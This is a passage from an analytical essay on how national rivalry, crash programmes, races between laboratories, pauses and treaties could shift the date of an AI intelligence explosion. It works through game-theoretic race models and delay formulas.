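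There is also evidence that some Chinese leaders want to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong* AI, where *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Beijing's city government adopted measures to promote it the following month, and the state supports a research institute there dedicated to general AI. Alibaba, like DeepSeek, says it is trying to build AGI. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and described a later superintelligence that would improve itself.

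China's aims are also hard to infer from its actions. Chan attributes China's focus on efficient models and applications partly to the shortage of chips and capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would probably also promote smaller models, useful products and a domestic chip industry. If Chinese companies got many more chips and still used them mainly to serve customers, that would be much better evidence of an aim other than AGI.

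The difference in aims could still affect the date. By Gan's formula, if a country had as many chips as the leader but put only half as many into research, it would take about four months longer to complete an 18-month takeoff. But a government can change its priorities faster than it can build a chip industry, and might well change them once it saw an intelligence explosion beginning elsewhere.

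### Do researchers outside Silicon Valley expect an intelligence explosion?

A company is more likely to use scarce chips to automate AI research if its staff believe this could lead to an intelligence explosion. Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that this belief is less common in China and Europe than in Silicon Valley. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, do not think an explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money. Several participants described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain, and a doctoral student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

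The evidence is thin. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. The team found ten of these through personal contacts and recommendations, and the rest through papers and conference workshops. They defined a frontier company as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so no participant worked at a leading Chinese one. They call their comparison between countries speculative.

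Scepticism may also depend more on employer than on country. The Chinese professor and the doctoral student both worked at universities, and American academics in the study were sceptical too. All the participants at frontier companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that managers encouraged this. A researcher at DeepSeek might have given similar answers. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the recent acceleration, so opinions in every country may have changed since.

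Scepticism does a follower little harm as long as the leader's successes show which methods work, as OpenAI's o1 did for DeepSeek. If China had led from the start, sceptical Chinese managers would have had no American success to persuade them, and they might have put off the most expensive experiments for years. Sceptical European managers might have done the same.

### Could a state-run crash programme go faster?

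A government that did believe in an intelligence explosion might try to hurry it with a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. In the United States, government money would add little, because Congress would struggle to match what companies already plan to invest. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output in their most expensive year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, which is about 2 per cent of output.

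A government could pool the compute that rival companies now use separately. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, while its leading company probably has 15 to 20 per cent. Combining all the US compute would give one project about four times as much as the leading company has, and on Gan's formula its takeoff would shorten from 18 months to about 11. A government could also speed up permits for power stations and data centres.

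That is the most pooling could achieve. The companies use different chips, so researchers would have to rewrite much of their software, and customers would lose the services that now help pay for the machines. If the merger disrupted research for six months, nearly all the gain would disappear. Some of the best researchers might also refuse to work for the government, and the companies would no longer be competing.

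China has more to gain from pooling because its chips are so scattered. If the government put two-thirds of the country's AI compute into one project, that project would have more than three times as much as the largest Chinese company does now. By the square-root rule, its research would go about 80 per cent faster. The $138 billion Chinese fund would help less, since it is meant to last twenty years and equals only about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend in a single year.

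China is running a crash programme in chipmaking, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. In 2014 the government set out to lead in every major part of the industry by 2030, and American export controls later made the effort much more urgent. Chinese companies' share of their home market for AI chips has since grown from no more than 10 per cent before 2023 to 41 per cent in 2025. They hope to increase production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, fivefold within one or two years. The programme has attracted customers and money quickly, but the engineering is slower, and a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen is probably still years from commercial use.

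Governments can also choose the wrong method. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for AI based on logical reasoning. It cost about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, and trained many researchers, but ordinary commercial computers overtook its specialised machines and the field moved on to other methods. The Manhattan Project avoided this risk by funding both uranium and plutonium. A crash programme would save the most time in a country that had scattered resources and already knew which method worked. China is in roughly that position as long as American companies keep showing it what is possible.

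## Does rivalry between countries bring the date forward?

Governments usually justify a crash programme by pointing to a rival. If the United States and China each work faster because they fear the other, having two countries do the research could affect the date more than which of them leads.

Dividing the research also slows it down. By Gan's formula, halving a project's chips lengthens an 18-month takeoff period by about four months. If two rivals split the chips equally and did not copy each other, each would have to raise the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 95 per cent to get back to about 18 months. Rivalry therefore brings the date forward only if it makes each side try much harder or buy many more chips.

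### The race argument

Shulman and Armstrong made an early version of this argument in a 2011 summary of a paper comparing an AI arms race with the nuclear one. They expected the advantage of arriving first to be far larger with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once an intelligence explosion had begun, a lag of only a few months could leave a country many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. But an accident with such an AI would threaten everyone, including countries outside the race.

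A country that hurries improves its own chance of winning the race but bears only part of the added danger. It therefore goes faster than it would if it took everyone's losses into account, and so do its rivals. Once they have all sped up, none is more likely to win than before, but they all arrive sooner and with fewer precautions than they would have chosen together.

Rivalry also weakens the case for waiting. Investors in a very uncertain project often do better to wait until they know more, but that advantage disappears if a rival could claim the payoff in the meantime. Tan uses this argument in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment even though both acknowledge that the result could be catastrophic.

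Rivalry can bring the date forward only if countries can give something up for speed, such as safety tests they could skip, chips that are serving customers, or money they would have spent elsewhere. A country already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to a rival.

### The number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, and the chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 − s. A team can therefore make up for lower ability by taking fewer precautions. How much safety it will give up depends on its enmity, e, which is 0 if it does not mind who wins and 1 if another team's success would be as bad as a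 disaster.

If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because differences in ability then decide the race and cutting corners gains little. The table uses the model's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
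|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more, because they can tell when a risk is worth taking. A leading team that can see a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

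The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of information in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that governments assume the worst about progress they cannot see, so a fast race in the open could be safer than a slow one in secret. She worries mainly about war, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors modelled accidents, so both could be right. Neither estimates how far a race would bring the date forward.

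### When does it pay to accelerate?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, asked when two governments would choose to hurry. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from 50 per cent to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country gains by accelerating alone when

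(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 40, and accelerating costs 10. Suppose also that x, the chance that a country accelerating alone still arrives second, is 30 per cent. A country that accelerates alone can then expect 72, compared with 70 if neither accelerates, while a country that holds back alone can expect 58. Both therefore accelerate, and each can expect 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had accelerated.

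With a cost of 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 62, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But if one accelerates, the other gets 38 if it stays careful and 50 if it accelerates too. A country that believes the other is racing can therefore start a race that neither wanted, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways to verify restraint.

They also modelled a longer contest in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn income from ordinary AI until it does. Cooperating on restraint becomes harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon, because the steady income from careful development then counts for less.

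In the RAND model, accelerating changes which country wins and how dangerous the result is, but not the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The model therefore explains why governments would try to go faster, but it doesn't show that trying would make AGI arrive sooner.

### Three laboratories, 18 months or 69

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives dates, but for competing laboratories rather than countries. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to put into research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

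| Arrangement | Compute in research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories, no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule gives all three laboratories the same research share, set at the level that is best for them jointly. Under this rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative danger by 0.25 percentage points, whereas for a racing laboratory the cut must be 8.3 points. Most of that difference comes from competition for the prize. If only one laboratory slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and by Gan's formula they would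 finish only about two months later.

Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would go at that speed. The 69 months depends on an equally uncertain assumption, that an unrestrained takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is 25 per cent, the common rule's research share rises to 0.72 per cent, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. If the danger were negligible, there would be no reason for a common rule to slow anyone down. Racing can therefore remove years of delay, but only if the alternative is an agreement among people who think the technology is very dangerous.

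Full sharing of findings would also remove the reason to race, according to Gan. If every laboratory published everything immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own discoveries created. They would slow to the common rule's pace. Real companies publish late and keep some work private. The paper leaves out foreign rivals, which can read what these companies publish, and its model doesn't count the work that sharing saves. Chinese companies share a great deal, which has helped them move faster.

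In Gan's model, each added laboratory brings its own chips, so the model may overstate how much more rivals speed up the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead splits a fixed pool of resources among the companies, and each divides its share between speed and safety. Total speed still rises with the number of companies, because each puts less into safety. Above a certain number of companies, they all race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

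### Most technologies are not races

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander pointed out that no country gained a lasting advantage by being first with electricity, cars or computers. Other countries copied these technologies, and every rich country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind has slightly worse aircraft. A short lead would be decisive only in a very fast takeoff, which would also be the hardest kind to control.

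Prasad and Welch reply in *AI Race* that a race can matter without having a finish line. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships. Neither could win for good, but each feared what the other might do during a temporary lead. Prasad and Welch worry that China might attack Taiwan if it briefly caught up in AI and expected to fall behind again.

A technology's arrival date depends less on whether countries are really racing to build it than on whether their governments think they are. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American programme, which continued at full speed for years after the German army had lost interest. The same could happen with AI if American leaders believe they are in a race and Chinese leaders do not. American leaders could also be wrong about how much they would gain by winning. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection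 by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, coming second would be much less frightening than Shulman and Armstrong supposed.

### Has fear of a foreign rival moved money?

It has in the past. Prasad and Welch repeat Winston Churchill's joke that the Admiralty demanded six battleships, the economists offered four, and the government compromised on eight. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA, whose budget exceeded 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, and ARPA, a research agency that paid for much of the early American work on AI.

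Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar effect in the 1980s. In response, the American military started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme. Neither produced the intelligent machines its supporters hoped for, so rivalry can bring money into a field long before anyone knows how to use it well.

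The Moon landing is probably the clearest case of rivalry changing a date by decades. Nobody could make money by sending people to the Moon, and no country sent anyone there again for fifty years after the last Apollo flight in 1972. AI has paying customers, so companies would be developing it even if no government felt threatened.

The response to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is a good test because the Chinese challenge surprised many Americans. Investors first reacted by selling, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, because R1 seemed to show that good models needed fewer chips. Some of the largest American spending plans were already under way. In early January, Microsoft had announced $80 billion for its financial year, and OpenAI and its partners unveiled the $500 billion Stargate project the day after R1 appeared, too soon for it to be a response.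 In February, Alphabet and Amazon announced about $75 billion and $100 billion, but they mainly cited customer demand.

OpenAI's Sam Altman did promise to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but he had already said in mid-January that it was about two weeks away. In China, Alibaba announced in February that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek may well have encouraged this, but it is also Chinese, so this would be rivalry within one country.

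Rivalry has had a more visible effect on policy. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and in July 2025 his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, along with an order to speed up permits for data centres. In December he cited the race with foreign adversaries to justify an executive order against state AI laws. These measures probably saved companies little time, because existing laws and permit refusals were barely slowing research.

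Rivalry can also slow research down, as American export controls have done in China. But some of the chips that Chinese companies could not buy went to American companies instead, so the controls' overall effect on when a singularity arrives is unclear.

In 2026 the American government did not consistently act as if it were in a race. It let Nvidia apply to sell H200 chips to China and delayed the release of leading American models. It probably would have done neither if it thought a few months would decide everything. Company leaders still cited the race. In January, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies must move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies. Such statements show how people defend AI spending, but they are weak evidence of what caused it.

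### Would American companies race without China?

AI companies would probably race each other even without a foreign rival. In Gan's model, three laboratories take 18 months with no foreign rival, and companies' behaviour suggests that they watch their American competitors most closely. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a rival chatbot within about ten weeks. In December 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken its models.

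Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives further evidence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. In 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers had only a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but thinks competition explains some of it too.

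Gan's results also imply a limit to how much a Chinese rival could shorten the takeoff period. If the rival put as much pressure on the three American laboratories as a fourth laboratory would, the period would fall from 18 months to 14.6. More pressure would have no further effect, because research would already be using every chip not reserved for safety. A Chinese company several months behind, with far fewer chips, would probably have a smaller effect.

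Rivalry could still matter by bringing in money for more chips. Nobody knows how much American AI investment depends on fear of China. If American companies would have a quarter less research compute without that fear, an 18-month takeoff would take 19.7 months by Gan's formula. A quarter seems high for an industry with so many paying customers. Foreign rivalry therefore probably brings the date forward by weeks or a few months if companies are already racing one another.

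### When a government wants to slow down

Rivalry could have a much larger effect by preventing a government from restraining its own companies. Many people would like such restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. The usual objection to restraint is that somebody else will build the technology. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", but argues that cooperation and deterrence could secure most of the benefits of racing with much less risk.

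Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a foreign rival narrows a government's choices. Suppose the American government could impose the common rule that stretches the takeoff period to 69 months. A rival six months behind and racing at full speed would overtake the United States after about 13.6 months. The slowest steady pace that keeps the American lead takes 47 months. The pace that keeps the lead and best reduces the danger to the whole world puts 2.5 per cent of compute into research and takes about 38 months. In this example, the rival shortens a cautious government's timetable by 22 to 31 months. If the government did nothing and its companies raced, they would finish in 18 months with or without the rival.

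If both countries paused, neither would be overtaken, but each would have to trust that the other was not secretly continuing. Inspections can deter cheating if they are likely to discover it before the cheat catches up. Gan finds that this becomes harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, compared with 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, until one of the countries would lose more from them than it gains from the agreement.

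In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. An agreement is also harder to reach when the follower has as much compute as the leader. A follower six months behind could then catch up in only 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original inspection cost. China's shortage of chips may therefore make a pause easier to negotiate.

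Gan chose how much the two governments value winning, cooperating and avoiding catastrophe, and had no evidence to guide the choice. With the higher risks from the paper's takeoff scenario, an agreement works only between about the sixth and tenth months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040. That pause would need cheaper inspections or other safeguards to last.

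Even a pause that both countries respected would delay the end of the takeoff period by less than the length of the pause, because the chips added during it would speed up later work. After a 19-month pause at the start, the leader would finish about nine months later than it would have without the pause. After a three-year pause, it would need less than four months to complete the takeoff.

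## What would happen to the date if the leading country stopped?

The United States could also pause without waiting for an agreement. Suppose it banned its companies from developing AI more capable than they already have but let them keep selling existing models, and no other country imposed a similar ban. The date of a singularity would then depend mainly on China, the closest follower.

### Who says China would win, and who doubts it

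Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Thiessen writes in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) that during the Cold War, the United States could always catch up in missiles by building them faster. But better AI helps to build better AI. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, whom Thiessen quotes, therefore thinks that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up. Dario Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but he shares part of this worry. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

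Some of the people who make this argument would gain from an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that told President Trump "America Must Win the AI War". Alexandr Wang placed it when he ran Scale AI, which, like Anduril, sells to the American military. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is about who would lead. Johnson could be right that China would take the lead, and a singularity could still come years later than it otherwise would have.

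*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That estimate covers only the time China would need to reach the point where American companies had stopped. It doesn't include the time needed to go further, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.

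Sceptics doubt that China would get much further soon. DMMF, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people repeat "if we don't build AGI, then China will" without defending it. DMMF pointed to China's trouble with chips, its weak record in original research and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the Communist Party. One reader thought AI already helps the Party keep power, so its leaders would hardly give it up. Another replied that China very likely could not build AGI alone in a year but probably could in a century.

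China would keep whatever it had already learned, including the American evidence that AI can speed up AI research. But it would have no new American models to distill or papers to read, and nobody to show it which expensive experiments were worth trying next.

### How long would the delay be?

If the leader was R months from a singularity when it stopped, and the follower was g months behind and can manage only a fraction v of the leader's pace on its own, then, as before,

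delay = (R + g) / v − R

If R is 24 months and g is 7 months, the delay is 7 months when v is 1, about 17 months when v is 0.75, 38 months when v is 0.5, and 100 months when v is 0.25.

The longest of these delays are probably too long, because the formula ignores the follower's growing stock of chips. A follower that reaches a hard problem several years late will have more compute by then than it has now. Gan's equation for the takeoff period allows for this. If compute doubles every six months in both countries, and research capacity therefore doubles every twelve, a follower working alone finishes after

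T = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(R/12) − 2^(−g/12)) / v]

months, and the delay is T − R. The difference between the two powers of 2 stands for the research the leader did in the last g months and would have done in the next R. Gan uses a similar formula for the time a follower needs to catch up, but doesn't apply it to the date of a singularity. The table compares the results, with R and g still at 24 and 7. In the middle column, the follower's compute doubles only once a year.

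| Follower's own pace (v) | Delay at a constant pace (months) | Delay if its compute doubles yearly | Delay if its compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 47 | 22 |
| 0.13 | 214 | 67 | 33 |

Growth in compute removes most of the extreme delays, but the result still depends most on v. An American halt might hardly change the date or might delay a singularity by more than five years.

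### What is China's own pace?

China's steady lag suggests an upper limit for v. A follower that copied nothing and stayed exactly six months behind would need as much research capacity as the leader had six months earlier. Gan calculates that this is 0.71 of the leader's current capacity. China has copied a good deal and has not clearly been catching up, so its v is probably below 0.7.

The figure based on compute is lower, about 0.38 by the square-root rule, because China has a seventh as much compute as the United States. Parrack compares leading companies instead of whole countries. An American company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, which makes v about 0.53. Both figures assume that Chinese researchers would choose experiments as well as American researchers do, even without American results to guide them.

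Gan's figure of 0.13 assumes that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. In a simpler version of Gan's calculation, with constant speeds and a year to catch up, the follower's own research supplies 6 per cent of its progress if it is four months behind, 20 per cent if it is six months behind, and 42 per cent if it is eight months behind. Most estimates of China's lag are between four and eight months, so this method can give almost any v below a half.

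For v between 0.13 and 0.53, an American halt two years before a singularity would delay it by 10 to 33 months if China's compute kept doubling every six months, and by 25 to 67 months if China's compute doubled only once a year.

Better evidence would have to come from periods when China had to manage without American help. The crackdown on distillation is one such test, though a partial one. Mythos Preview may be another, since Anthropic announced what the model could do but did not publish how it worked. If Chinese companies matched it much later than March 2027, the end of scaling01's forecast range, that would suggest they depend heavily on seeing American methods. It would also help to compare how much compute a Chinese company needs to train a model from scratch to a given level with how much an American company needs using only its own methods.

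### How long could the United States stop and still finish first?

In one of Gan's examples, the leader stops for three years at the start of the takeoff period while the follower carries on. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after 12 months, but the chips the leader adds during the halt let it reach a singularity first, 39.6 months after the halt began. It would have taken 18 months without the halt, so the world's first singularity still happens in the leading country, but nearly 22 months later.

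By the same equations, the follower would need about 48 months to finish alone, so the leader could wait nearly 46 months and still finish first. If the follower's own pace were half the leader's instead of 13 per cent of it, the follower would finish in about 29 months, and the leader could wait only about 21 months.

So China would not necessarily reach a singularity first, even if the United States stopped for a year or more. But these figures depend on American companies continuing to buy chips at the old rate while forbidden to use them to train better models. They might, since many customers would still want the existing models. China could also use its temporary lead, for example by attacking American data centres before the United States restarted.

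### Where would the companies and researchers go?

Vinge expected that a country which banned the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. This might be an American company in another country. The largest AI companies already have offices in several countries. If a company could leave with its staff and its best model, g would be zero in its new home.

The American government would probably try to prevent this. In October 2022 it forbade Americans, wherever they lived, to support advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and many American engineers soon stopped working for Chinese chip companies. It could make a similar rule for AI. It could also pay people to stay. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research, so they would be less tempted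 to sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so a similar scheme might be affordable.

Moving the computers would be harder. Suppose a company 24 months from a singularity moved to Britain or the Gulf with all its staff but had only half as much compute there. It would finish about five months late if it could keep doubling its compute every six months, and about four years late if it could buy no new chips. The company would need Nvidia or another American designer to keep supplying it, so the US government could slow it more by stopping chip exports than by stopping researchers from leaving.

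The exiled company would struggle to replace even half of its compute. The leading American company has perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 per cent. The company would therefore need roughly half of those other countries' chips. Some of these chips are in data centres owned by American companies, which would be bound by American law. A host government could seize the data centres and let the exiles use them, but this would be a serious risk because it would cut the country off from future American chips.

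### Stolen models and chip sales

Theft would bring the follower closer to where the leader stopped. With v at 0.5 and a constant pace, a stolen copy of the best American model would cut the delay from 38 months to 24. If the follower's compute were growing, the theft would save only two or three months, because the follower would soon have closed the gap anyway. Records of American experiments might be more useful than a finished model, since they could also help with problems that nobody had yet solved.

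Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal or copy its way to the frontier, and thinks a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. A halt would give them more time, and they would create nothing new to steal. Chinese companies could still distill the existing models, but that would only bring them up to the level where American progress had stopped. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information about attempts to copy their models. In Gan's model, if methods spread half as fast, the follower would take about 15 months to catch up with a halted leader, instead of 12.

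Selling chips to China could undo much of the delay. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. If the United States halted research and a quarter of the chips that its own companies would have bought went to China, China's share of new AI compute would rise from 10 to 28 per cent. By the square-root rule, v would rise from about 0.37 to 0.62. With compute doubling every six months, the delay would halve from about 16 months to 8.

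### Might China slow down too?

Much of the pressure on Chinese companies comes from American ones, and one reply to DMMF suggested that China would develop AI more carefully if it no longer had to keep up. China's government already emphasizes applying AI more than building AGI. If China halved its research compute, v would fall by about 30 per cent.

Distrust makes China less likely to slow down by choice. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a state newspaper, thought American calls to slow AI down and American refusals to stop were both meant to contain China. They might say the same of an American halt, particularly if tighter chip controls came with it. The measures that would do most to lower v could therefore also make China less willing to slow down.

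Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent, because the American halt did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. This helped to produce a treaty banning such weapons, which both countries signed in 1972, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon afterwards, and some of the people who worked on it believed that the Americans had never stopped.

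### If both countries stopped

Most campaigners for a pause want countries to pause together. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted such a treaty. It would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research.

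The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations.

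To enforce the limits, the parties would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored building. Inspectors would check that large data centres were running existing models rather than training new ones. Neither government would have to trust the other's reports, because each could also check them with its own intelligence agencies.

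The draft also bans research into better training methods, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues argue that the limits on compute would fail without this ban. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. A single discovery could also make the limits obsolete without much warning. The transformer saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

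If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Suppose that country was 24 months behind and could progress at a quarter of the leader's pace, and the leader had been 24 months from a singularity. The singularity would come two years late if the country's compute doubled every six months, and a little over four years late if it doubled every year. The two governments could delay it much longer by keeping chips from countries outside the agreement. The draft agreement calls for this and allows stronger measures if export controls and sanctions fail.

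The draft agreement sets no end date and would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. It also acknowledges that, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place, a country that openly broke it might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but would also take away the AI services that people already use.

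The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a more gradual joint slowdown. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. Its plan would let AI reach the level of top human experts before the pause and require companies to publish how they train their frontier models. Publishing these methods would be dangerous in a race because it would help every follower, but under an agreement it would make secret work easier to notice.

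The plan is also meant to make cheating less rewarding. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal to build new data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new machines without attacking its territory. Both countries would then have roughly as much compute as when they signed.

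### The California lawsuit

Four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) are suing to stop frontier development in one jurisdiction. On 12 November 2026 they asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

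The case depends on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including AI that improves itself and the development of AGI or superintelligence. No court had ruled and no defendant had responded when the article appeared on 13 November.

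The suit seeks more than most politicians or company leaders support. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, proposes principles for American legislation that would fall short of a halt. Democrats have won control of Congress and stress the need for regulation, but Trump still wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China.

Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs might not delay a singularity by much. An order against five companies would leave Amazon and Microsoft free to continue, and both own enormous numbers of chips. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier when it came out in December. California law would rarely stop researchers at the five companies from moving to Amazon. If enough of them moved, the delay might be about six months, or less if they brought what they knew. An order could delay a singularity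 longer if it led courts or Congress to stop every American company, but the appeals alone might last beyond 2027, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

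## Would an intelligence explosion be different if it began in another country?

An intelligence explosion that began in Beijing might differ from one that began in San Francisco, even if it came on the same date. It could spread from data centres into factories more quickly, and its developers might take different precautions. A different government would have the first chance to use the results.

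### From software to factories

An intelligence explosion would begin in software, but it could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots can build more factories, chips and robots. Today a company that buys more machines soon needs more people to run them, and the supply of workers is limited. If AI could control robots well enough to replace those people, factories could build the robots that run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that doubling all the factories, robots and AI systems would more than double output if the extra AI systems also found more efficient methods. Growth would then keep speeding up until natural resources ran short.

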